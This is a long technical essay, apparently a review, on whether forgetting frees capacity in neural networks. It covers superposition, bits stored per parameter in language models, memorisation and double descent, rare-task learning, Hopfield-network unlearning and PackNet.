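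The codes that use fewer neurons are more limited. The local code can represent any set of objects at once, such as a red circle and a blue square. The compositional code activates the same four neurons for that pair as for a blue circle and a red square. The dense code can represent only one object at a time, and a later neuron generally can't use a weighted sum to pick out all the red objects.

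Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ patterns, so it can represent at most m features. If no two features ever occur together, it can distinguish 2ᵐ of them, although reading them requires a non-linear function. Sparse features fall between these cases because most combinations of them rarely occur, so the network can use those patterns to represent something else.

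A compositional code is therefore efficient when many objects have the same properties in different combinations, while superposition is efficient for representing many unrelated things that seldom occur together. A code can also combine the two, for instance by letting the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes another. Using many neurons is inefficient only when the extra neurons repeat information unnecessarily.

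### Computing many functions with the same neurons

Spreading can save even more room when neurons have to compute new features. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 on-off inputs, of which at most two are active at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron for each pair, the layer would need 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller design, which Shi and colleagues describe. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are. To check whether inputs a and b are both active, we average the activations of all neurons that receive both.

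For example, if each of 10,000 neurons is connected to a random tenth of the inputs, about 100 neurons receive both a and b. When a and b are active, all of these neurons have an activation of 1, so their average activation is 1. When a is active with some other input c, only the neurons that also receive c respond. These are about a tenth of the 100, so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of ½ separates the two cases.

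Each AND involves about 100 neurons, and each neuron takes part in about 5,000 ANDs. An AND therefore takes up about 1/5,000 of each of its 100 neurons, or 0.02 of a neuron in total. If we used only one of the 10,000 neurons for each AND to save room, about 50 ANDs would share each neuron, and its activation couldn't show which of them was true. The ANDs can share neurons only because each uses a different combination of many neurons. Removing one AND would free almost no capacity, since thousands of others use the same neurons.

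The general theorem is less practical than this example. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons need only grow in proportion to (log d)⁸, where d is the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with √d.

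Adler and Shavit's limit on computation, described in the first section, applies to a harder version of the problem, in which the network's parameters must be able to specify any list of d′ ANDs in any order. Shi and colleagues report that this takes at least on the order of d′ log d′ bits of parameters. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 bits per function for a million functions, however many neurons each function involves. This gives the minimum width of a few thousand neurons, while Adler and Shavit's design needs about 20,000. Hänni and colleagues need fewer neurons for large d because the list of all pairs is fixed, so the parameters don't have to specify which functions to compute.

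In Adler and Shavit's design, how an input is encoded also depends on how many outputs it affects. Inputs that affect only a few outputs have separate channels for those outputs, while inputs that affect many go through a shared code.

In these designs, averaging many neurons leaves a small error in each result, and the errors could accumulate over several layers. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct them, though they give only a proof sketch for deep networks. Adler and Shavit recover each result exactly before passing it on, but their basic design allows at most two active inputs, and its size grows quickly if more can be active.

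### What small trained networks learn

Although such designs exist, training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues provided early evidence that it can find something similar by training a small network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. The obvious solution uses two ReLU neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. The network had too few neurons for that and learned to share them among inputs. Where one input wrongly raised another input's output, a second neuron lowered that output, and the final ReLU set any negative remainder to zero.

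Later experiments have been harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The original network included a random matrix that mixed the features slightly, so the neurons had to fit ReLU(f) + Mf, where M describes the mixing, rather than just ReLU(f). When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs and that the full mechanism remains unclear.

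Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the error measure used in training. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them about equally well. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

The change makes sense because higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ under squared error, but four times as much under the fourth power. Ignoring a feature causes large errors on that feature, while sharing neurons causes small errors on many features.

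The researchers also tested whether the network used this code. They moved the activations that represented one feature to the neurons that represented another. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output changed to the second feature. The shared code was not perfect, since outputs rose only about 0.81 times as fast as they should have.

The three studies share a senior author, so the researchers are partly revising their own result. The studies show that a small network can learn to spread functions over shared neurons, but may instead drop half of the functions. Language models train with neither of these error measures, so we can't tell from these experiments which solution they tend to learn.

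### Splitting neurons without adding weights

If features interfere because they have to share neurons, adding neurons should help even when the number of weights stays the same. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, using the neuron-splitting experiment from the previous section. They trained a small network, then replaced each neuron with two or four and divided its inputs among them. Splitting a neuron duplicates its outgoing weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights constant. They then trained the original and split networks for the same additional time.

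In one task, the network was given eight groups of four variables and had to decide whether all four were true in at least one group. The original network had eight neurons and was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two while keeping the four variables of each group together raised its accuracy to 99.4%. Splitting the neurons at random raised it to 88.7%, about half as large an improvement.

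Random splitting works because it breaks up pairs of groups that interfere. If a new neuron receives each input with probability 1/2, it receives all four variables of a particular group with probability 1/16, but all eight variables of two particular groups with probability 1/256. Since there are twice as many neurons, the number that can represent a whole group falls to 1/8 of the original, and the number in which two whole groups can interfere falls to 1/128.

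An eighth may still be plenty when there are many neurons, but with only eight neurons, there is a roughly 40% chance that no new neuron receives all four variables of a given group. This may explain why random splitting did much worse than careful splitting in this task.

On image classification, random splitting did about as well as splitting by estimated features. Kong and colleagues suggest that their method probably did not identify the true features there, so how features are assigned to neurons may still matter. In one image test, a network whose 32 neurons were split into 128 matched an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights.

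In the tasks with groups of variables, splitting also raised the features' total capacity, measured by the same formula, and the networks whose capacity rose most tended to gain the most accuracy. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse if the new neurons' inputs could overlap. The benefit therefore came from separating features and did not require the networks to forget any.

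### The same algorithm on more or fewer neurons

The most direct test of the original claim would compare networks that represent the same knowledge with different numbers of neurons. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, come close to this. ("Grokking" is when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.) They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, which means dividing the sum by 31 and keeping the remainder. All the successful networks learned the same method, which represents numbers as angles on a circle.

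With standard training, the first layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons, based on the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. About 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the learning signals so that they were equally strong for every neuron in that layer. Networks trained this way used the equivalent of 254 neurons.

| | Concentrated network | Spread network | New network |
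|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 | – |
| Accuracy on new additions | 99.8% | 97.6% | – |
| Neurons removable in order of weight, smallest first | 62% | 20% | – |
| Training epochs needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Training epochs needed to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Each pruning figure is the share of neurons that the researchers could remove while keeping accuracy above 90%. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

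The results for subtraction support part of the claim. The spread network had less room for a new task and took more than twice as long to learn it. When Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network, its learning time rose from about 650 to 1,200 epochs, so those neurons accounted for about two thirds of the difference. But deleting neurons at random damaged the spread network less than the concentrated one.

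But the spread network didn't need all the neurons it used. With a more selective pruning method, the researchers could remove 160 of its 256 neurons before accuracy fell to 90%, compared with 191 in the concentrated network. The same method of addition therefore needed no more than about 96 neurons in the spread network and 65 in the concentrated one. Counting the neurons that take part greatly overstates how many the knowledge requires.

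Spare neurons also didn't help with every new task. Both networks learned multiplication more slowly than a new network did, with only a small difference between the two. When the new task required only a different output for each sum, such as adding 7 to every answer, neither network had a consistent advantage.

The concentrated network had spare neurons while it could still add almost perfectly, so it could make room for subtraction without losing its ability to add. Spare neurons may not benefit a network, though. When Sager and colleagues made a similar change to the training of a 30-million-parameter language model, the share of nearly unused neurons fell from 24% to 1.3%, and the model predicted new text better.

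## How facts compete for storage in the weights

The storage capacity of a network's weights, measured in bits, limits how many facts it can learn. The number of neurons gives only a rough idea of how much more it can learn. Forgetting some facts can make room for others only if the weights are close to capacity and lack of room is what stops the network from learning more.

### Counting the bits in a biography

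The number of bits of fact in a page of real text is hard to measure, because much of the page repeats or follows from other text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using short English biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and the wording varied between biographies.

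Recording one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes 16 bits, an employer is one of 263 and takes 8, and all of a person's attributes together take 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. For N people, this adds about log₂(160 million/N) bits per person, or 3 bits if there are 20 million people.

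A model that is unsure of a fact gets partial credit. Identifying one university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits, so a model that gives the right one a probability of 1/4 lacks 2 bits and counts as having stored the other 6.2. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these amounts for the names and attributes only, since predicting a phrase like "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. Because the facts are random, Allen-Zhu and Li could prove that the weights must hold at least this total, apart from small correction terms.

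In one study, versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters were trained on facts about up to 10 million people. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, counting all wordings, the best models at every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. When training presented each fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

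The limit hardly depended on where the model could store facts. Deep and shallow models reached it, and so did models without MLP layers, which contain the neurons studied in most of the research in earlier sections. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without giving figures, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This is further evidence that knowledge can be spread across many layers and still be stored compactly.

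### Useful facts among junk

Most training data contains text that is not worth learning. To see how this affects useful facts, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training text from the biographies they wanted the model to learn and the rest from biographies of 100 million other invented people. They still showed the model each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long as it would have without the other biographies.

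The models then stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. The table below converts the reported ratios into approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

| Other seven eighths of the training text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None (useful biographies only) | 100 | 1 |
| None (useful biographies only) | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 |
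| 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 100 million people, with useful text tagged | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 million people, with useful text tagged | 300 | 1 |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | 1 |

The junk did not fill the weights, because the models learned almost none of it. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures each, training includes 20 million useful biographies and 140 million junk ones, and each junk person appears about 1.4 times. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, apparently because they left out the factor of seven. Either number is far too low for a model to learn much about any of the junk people.

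The junk data mainly slowed learning, and longer training made up for much of the loss, though not all of it within the experiment. At 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk data still stored about 2.6 times less useful knowledge than models trained without it for the same number of exposures.

The tag was a special token at the start of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The training data did not explain the token. At 100 exposures, adding the tag increased the amount of useful knowledge stored tenfold. At 300 exposures, the model with the tag stored as much useful knowledge as it did after 100 exposures without junk.

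A tag removes no data and frees no weights, so a shortage of storage can't explain most of the loss at 100 exposures. A more likely cause is that the model couldn't distinguish the useful biographies from the rest. When a name is unfamiliar, the best prediction spreads probability evenly over all birth dates. Seven out of eight biographies train the model to do this, which works against learning the useful dates until the model recognises the useful names. With the tag, the model can spread probability evenly on untagged text and learn the dates in tagged text. This would also explain why the 1,000 repeated people did no harm, since the model soon learns their dates and stops spreading probability evenly for them.

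Recognising the useful names takes some storage, but not enough to matter here. Picking out 200,000 names from 100 million takes about 10 bits per name, compared with 48 bits for the facts about each person.

The junk experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that forgetting frees capacity. Leaving the junk out of the training data would have helped, but so did labelling the useful text, and neither requires a model to forget anything it has learned.

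Real web text competes more strongly for capacity than random biographies do because a model can learn a lot from it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses this case by assuming that a model has a fixed capacity and allocates each unit where it reduces the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues applied the same principle of marginal returns to feature directions.

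Suppose that storing one more bit about web text reduces the loss by 5 units in a small model but by only 1 unit in a large model, which has already stored the most useful patterns. If a bit about the biographies reduces the loss by 2 units in either model, the small model should learn no biographies and the large one should learn some. Making the biographies a larger share of the training text increases the loss reduction from each bit about them. This can raise it above 5 units, at which point the small model should learn some biographies too.

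Deleting the small model's knowledge of web text would not change these values. If training continued on the same mixture, the best use of the freed bits would be to relearn the web text.

### Two bits or 3.6 bits

A model can predict text well without having stored it. If it can do arithmetic, it can give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen the answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from this kind of generalisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns in the data.

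A model that assigns probability p to a text can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. If a sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the sentence takes 110 bits with the trained model, the memorised amount is zero, because the reference model compresses the sentence better.

To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That equals about 36,000 strings, and training the model on more strings did not raise the total. The average over all their model sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so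 doubling the precision of the weights added only 9% to capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure comes from the losses of models trained in 16-bit precision. Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made through quantisation (rounding the weights), but that was a separate experiment.

A model trained on the biographies must also learn some English, which the measurement doesn't count. Training on the biographies was also much shorter. A model that Morris and colleagues trained on 36,000 strings would be exposed to each string about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies.

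But neither difference seems to be the main reason for the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on random facts with no English around them. Each fact consisted of three tokens for a subject, a relation and an object, and the models saw each fact up to 40,000 times. For each of the six largest datasets, the smallest model that learned every fact stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

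Basareh and colleagues counted only perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorised strings, which favours the higher figure. But Allen-Zhu and Li also gave partial credit and never measured more than 2.3. The task may explain much of the remaining difference. A fact has one cue, such as a person's name and the word "born", whereas a model can recognise a random string from many combinations of its earlier tokens. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

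Basareh and colleagues report, as their main result, that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width, which sounds quite different from 2 bits per parameter. This result leaves out the embedding table, which stores a vector for every token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the smallest model that learned it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Each of those parameters would have to store 152 bits, which is impossible with 16-bit or even 32-bit numbers. The table contained 99% of the parameters and must have stored most of the facts.

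Capacity per parameter can also be much lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter when small models memorised random answers to short questions. So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate for well-rehearsed facts and 3.6 for random text, but we shouldn't assume either figure holds for language models in general.

### From training examples to general features

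These measurements show how much a network stores in total, but not how stored items and general features share a layer. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They trained the model repeatedly on a fixed set of examples rather than on an endless supply of new ones. The model had two dimensions for 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1.

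When the training set was small, the feature directions looked disordered, while the activations for the training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The model represented each example as if it were a feature. With T examples in two dimensions, each had 2/T of a dimension, by a measure similar to feature capacity. Examples are ideal for superposition because the model never has to represent two at once.

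When the training set had about 5,000 examples or more, the model instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At sizes in between, neither pattern was clear, and the models did worse on new data than those trained on smaller or larger sets. This rise and fall of the error is called double descent. Each training set had its own models, so the experiment shows an effect of the amount of data and doesn't show that a single network moves from examples to features during training.

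The polygons also show how a limit on directions becomes a limit on bits. Henighan and colleagues point out that a plane could hold any number of perpendicular training examples if the network's numbers had unlimited precision. But in a polygon with 1,000 corners, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.99998. To tell them apart, the model has to amplify a difference of 0.00002 about 50,000 times, which requires large and very precise weights.

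Morris and colleagues found double descent in models trained on real text too, starting where the training data exceeded the model's capacity in bits. They suggest that a model that can't store every sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and so learns general patterns. If this is right, the model generalises partly because it is short of storage, and freeing storage wouldn't necessarily improve the model.

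Other results suggest that limited capacity isn't the only reason models switch from memorising examples to learning general features. Adam Jermyn repeated the toy experiment and found that the models switched when the training set contained each feature about ten times, and that penalising large weights more heavily did not change this point. Song and Ye trained models on division modulo a prime number. Some small models were estimated to have enough capacity to memorise the training examples but learned the general rule without memorising them first. In larger models, memorisation was faster than learning the rule and came first.

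Jermyn also tested what happens when training repeats an example. With 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, the model gave directions to that example and to only four general features, with the repeated example taking the place of the fifth. Repeating an example only two or three times did not have this effect.

This is an unusually direct demonstration of a memorised item displacing general knowledge. Removing the extra copies from the training set should bring the fifth feature back, since models trained without repeats learned five. But Jermyn did not try deleting the example from a trained model, and deleting one example would help a layer with thousands of dimensions much less.

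### Why small models miss rare tasks

If common knowledge crowds out rare knowledge, the effect should be strongest in small models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this first with a network that had to perform 32 simple tasks using one shared layer. Each task depended on its own set of features, some of which mattered more than others.

The best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the greatest utility. A feature's utility is its strength within a task multiplied by the frequency of that task. Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the data and the other 5%, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities for the common task are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the strongest feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore stores only features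 of the common task, although it could learn the rare task well if that were the only one. A network of width 5 also stores the strongest feature of the rare task.

The trained networks followed this rule. Training the narrow networks ten times longer did not improve their performance on rare tasks. These networks are linear, though, so they can't use superposition to fit in more features, as networks with a non-linear readout might.

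A narrow network begins to learn a rare task whenever the task comes up, but the next batches of common data undo the change. Huang and colleagues call this gradient interference. It happens when training updates the weights, whereas interference between overlapping features happens when the network reads its activations. In the two-task example, a width-4 network that learns the rare feature will soon lose it to the common feature with a utility of 0.059.

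To show this, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented all the missed examples at once, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and could build on it. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, its errors on them are small and change the weights only slightly.

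The researchers then trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text, at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 arbitrary tokens, and the other was modular addition. They used half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for training and half for testing.

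Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies and got both training and test examples right. The models did worse on the comparison task when the team inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary text changed the weights that the comparison task relied on, using the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the update from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task, with a spread of 0.09 from batch to batch. They attribute this to random collisions between the two. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001 and the spread was 0.02, so ordinary text hardly affected the task in either direction.

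A lack of bits can't be the whole reason the small models failed. There are 100! ways to order 100 tokens, so the hidden order contains log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 20 million parameters can store 40 million bits. Even if other text had filled all of that capacity, storing the order would have displaced only a tiny part of it. The task appeared too rarely for what the models learned about it to survive the updates from everything else. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient remedy than making the model larger.

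The gradient measurements cover one artificial task, and the largest model is small by current standards. The study also varies model size rather than removing anything from the models, so it doesn't show that a small model would learn rare tasks if it forgot common ones.

### How full a model has to be

The 20 million invented biographies contain 20 million × (47.6 + 3), or about 1 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, so the biographies would take up about 7% of its capacity. They would fill a model with 500 million parameters.

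Forgetting 1,000 of these people would free about 50,000 bits, or 0.0004% of the larger model. If a typical unlearning request covers a few thousand facts of similar size, it could free only a negligible amount of storage, no matter how many neurons those facts involve.

When a model sees each fact many times in training, competition for storage affects what it ends up knowing only when it is nearly full. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned almost everything up to 1.8 bits per parameter, about 90% of the 2-bit limit. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 1 bit per parameter, so competition begins with fewer facts.

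Learning slows well before a model's capacity is full. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs a model needs to memorise random answers is roughly 12 × e^(11.1f), where f is the fraction of its capacity that the answers take up. They tested this for f between 2% and 51%. The formula gives about 37 epochs at 10%, 190 at 25% and 3,100 at 50%. Halving the data for a model that would otherwise be half full therefore cuts the number of epochs by a factor of about 16, even though the model had room for all of it. This comparison is between models trained from scratch on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show whether a trained model would learn faster after unlearning.

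Language models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model is full in the sense that there is always more it could store. But if training already prioritises the most useful information, freed bits will go to information that was not quite useful enough to store before, and the gain will be small.

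The room for facts may also be much smaller than the totals suggest. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's budget for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its number of parameters, because structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity and training methods discourage pure memorisation. The argument is theoretical, and the budget has not been measured in the paper. If it were a hundredth of the 14 billion bits, a 7-billion-parameter model could learn fewer than 3 million of the invented people, and forgetting a large body of facts would make more difference to the remaining ones. Developers can also reduce the demand for storage by training a model to look facts up.

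Free storage doesn't guarantee that a model will learn more. Duan and colleagues (2024, summarised in *Position*, 2026) found that language models memorise new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. Very early in training, a model may not yet have learned enough about language to store a passage. This obstacle should be smaller for a trained model, because unlearning leaves most of its knowledge of language in place. However, the further training that fills the freed storage can also overwrite old facts.

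## Whether forgetting makes room in associative memories and in sequential training

Most of the evidence about storage compares separate models, so it can't show what happens when a single model forgets something. Associative memories are simple enough for us to work this out exactly. The best understood is the Hopfield network, in which every memory is spread over all the weights.

### The limit of a Hopfield network

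A Hopfield network has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. To store a pattern, we add 1/N to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in the pattern, and subtract 1/N if they have different values. After P patterns, the weight between neurons i and j is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over all P patterns. This is called the Hebbian rule. A network of 100 neurons has 4,950 weights, and each new pattern changes all of them.

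To recall a pattern, we start the network in a damaged version of it. The neurons then update one at a time, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' values. Every change lowers the energy, −½ Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where Sᵢ is the current value of neuron i. The network therefore ends up in a stable state, which should be the stored pattern.

Interference between patterns limits how many the network can hold. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes about 1 to each neuron's input, in the direction that keeps the neuron's value. If the patterns are random, each of the others adds a random amount of typical size 1/√N, and together they add about √(P/N), where N is the number of neurons and P is the number of patterns. With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, this interference is about 0.32 and flips roughly one neuron in 1,300. With 200 patterns, it is about 0.45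 and flips roughly one in 80.

Each flipped neuron also disturbs the inputs of all the others. *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes how, beyond about 0.138 stored patterns per neuron, a single flip can trigger so many others that recall fails. Below this limit, the network settles close to the stored pattern with a few errors.

The first estimate of the limit was slightly higher, at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. It came from simulations of networks of 30 and 100 neurons in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). With 15 patterns in 100 neurons, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states.

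At the limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons holds 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each in 499,500 weights. That is about 0.28 bits per weight, compared with around 2 bits per parameter for facts in language models.

Since the weights are a sum over patterns, subtracting a pattern's contribution deletes it exactly. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons has stored 150 patterns and can no longer recall them reliably. If we subtract 20 of them, the weights are the same as if the network had only ever stored the other 130, so it can recall those again. Forgetting makes room here, but every pattern involves all the neurons and takes up the same amount of room, so we can't learn from this example whether forgetting more widely spread knowledge frees more.

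### Unlearning that deletes no chosen memory

A different kind of unlearning raises the limit much further. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, repeated three steps:

1. Set every neuron to a random value.
2. Let the network update until it reaches a stable state.
3. Change the weights as if storing that state, but with the opposite sign and only a small fraction of the strength.

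The procedure unlearns whatever states it reaches, so it doesn't need a list of the stored memories. Many of these states are spurious, meaning that they are stable but were never stored. In one example with 16 neurons, two memories agree on the first eight neurons and are opposite on the other eight, and a third memory differs from them on half of the first eight. The network then has a spurious state in which each neuron takes the value it has in at least two of the three memories. This state differs from each memory on only four neurons. Hopfield and colleagues compare it to knowing a white Walter, a black Walter and a grey Harold, and recalling a grey Walter.

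They tested the procedure on a network with 32 neurons and five memories, using a strength of 0.01. At this strength, each step raises the energy of the state the network reaches by 1% of the amount that storing that state would lower it. Before unlearning, random starting states led to the most easily reached memory about three times as often as to the least easily reached one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made the network less likely to end in a spurious state. States with low energy tend to attract the most starting states, so the procedure weakens them most often. It sometimes weakens real memories too, and too many steps eventually destroy them.

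Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning*, later simulated networks of 300 to 800 neurons and estimated that unlearning raises the storage limit from about 0.14 to 0.589 patterns per neuron. Below the new limit, the network can store every memory without errors.

Too few or too many steps leave some memories unstable. For 240 memories in 800 neurons at a strength of 0.01, their fitted formulas imply that all the memories are stable after about 12,000 steps and that some become unstable again after about 27,000. The network corrected damaged patterns best near the beginning of this range, where it did as well as a network trained by a method that uses the full list of memories at every step.

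*Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023) explains the improvement through the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Random patterns overlap slightly by chance, and the directions that several patterns share have the largest eigenvalues, so the weights amplify them most. Unlearning mainly lowers the largest eigenvalues and hardly changes most of the directions. Weights that amplified every combination of the stored patterns equally would return each pattern without interference, provided the patterns did not fill the whole space. Equal eigenvalues also gave the smallest total overlap in the toy models.

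To check this explanation, they replaced the random starts with a calculation. Their simplest version computes the directions once, from the original weights, and then repeatedly lowers whichever eigenvalue is largest. It never recalls a memory or a spurious state, yet it reaches a limit of about 0.57.

Unlearning also weakens the memories we want to keep, but it weakens the interference more. In *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) study a variant that corrects the weights in one step, and they reproduce Nokura's approximate formula for the strength of the signal and the interference. According to the formula, with 0.2 patterns per neuron and their main settings, the signal falls from 1 to 0.67 and the interference from 0.45 to 0.21, so the ratio of signal to interference rises from 2.2 to 3.1. Takeuchi and colleagues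 estimate a storage limit of 0.272 patterns per neuron at these settings and about 0.4 at the best ones.

A network with 400 patterns in 1,000 neurons can't recall them until it goes through unlearning, after which it can recall them all. Unlearning uses only the weights, so they must already have contained the information about the patterns, and interference was preventing the network from using it. The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron applies to the Hebbian rule. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical upper bound of 2 random patterns per neuron when the weight from one neuron to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction.

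The increase therefore comes from using the weights more efficiently, and the network doesn't have to give up any memory. Better storage could achieve the same increase without a separate unlearning phase. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) describes a related unlearning rule with a limit of 1 pattern per neuron, then adds a step that strengthens the stored memories. The combination makes recall more robust to noise, and the paper concludes that removal alone is not enough.

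Removing spurious states can also be harmful. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) argues that an associative memory can begin to generalise once it is loaded beyond its capacity. Some mixtures of stored patterns may then be useful, which fits Morris and colleagues' suggestion that limited storage helps language models to generalise.

### Old memories that fade

If we keep adding patterns to a Hopfield network, it eventually loses old and new ones alike. Hopfield avoided this in his 1982 work by limiting the weights. In a network of 100 neurons, each weight could only be a whole number from −3 to 3, and each new memory changed it by 1. If a weight was already at 3, an increase had no effect, but a decrease still lowered it to 2. New memories therefore gradually erased the old ones, while recent memories could still be recalled with slightly more noise.

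We can use a similar scheme to estimate how fading limits recall. Suppose all the weights shrink by 1% before the network stores each new memory. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the interference then levels off at about 0.22, however many memories the network stores. The signal of a memory falls to 0.99ᵏ after k further memories. If recall needs a signal-to-interference ratio of about 2.7, as at the 0.138 limit, the network can recall roughly the last 50 memories.

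That is far fewer than 138, but the network can keep learning indefinitely. The fading makes room without anyone choosing what to delete. But it would be a poor way to keep useful knowledge, because what the network loses depends only on age.

### Reusing weights between tasks

Networks trained by gradient descent don't add up memories in this way. Training on a new task changes whichever weights reduce the current error, and this often ruins performance on earlier tasks, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Such forgetting doesn't mean that the new task needed the room.

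PackNet, a method that Mallya and Lazebnik published in 2018, makes room for a new task without losing the old one. After training a network on one task, it removes the weights closest to zero, often at least half of the total, and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes those weights and trains the removed ones on the next task. The network still uses the frozen weights for the new task, but training can't change them. If each task keeps half of the weights that are still free, the first task gets half of the network's weights, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

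Mallya and Lazebnik used this method to add three image classification tasks to a network that already classified general images. Its accuracy on each task was close to that of a separate network. PackNet requires a task label for each input, because each task uses its own subset of the weights. The removed weights contributed little to the old task, so removing them frees room with almost no loss of knowledge.

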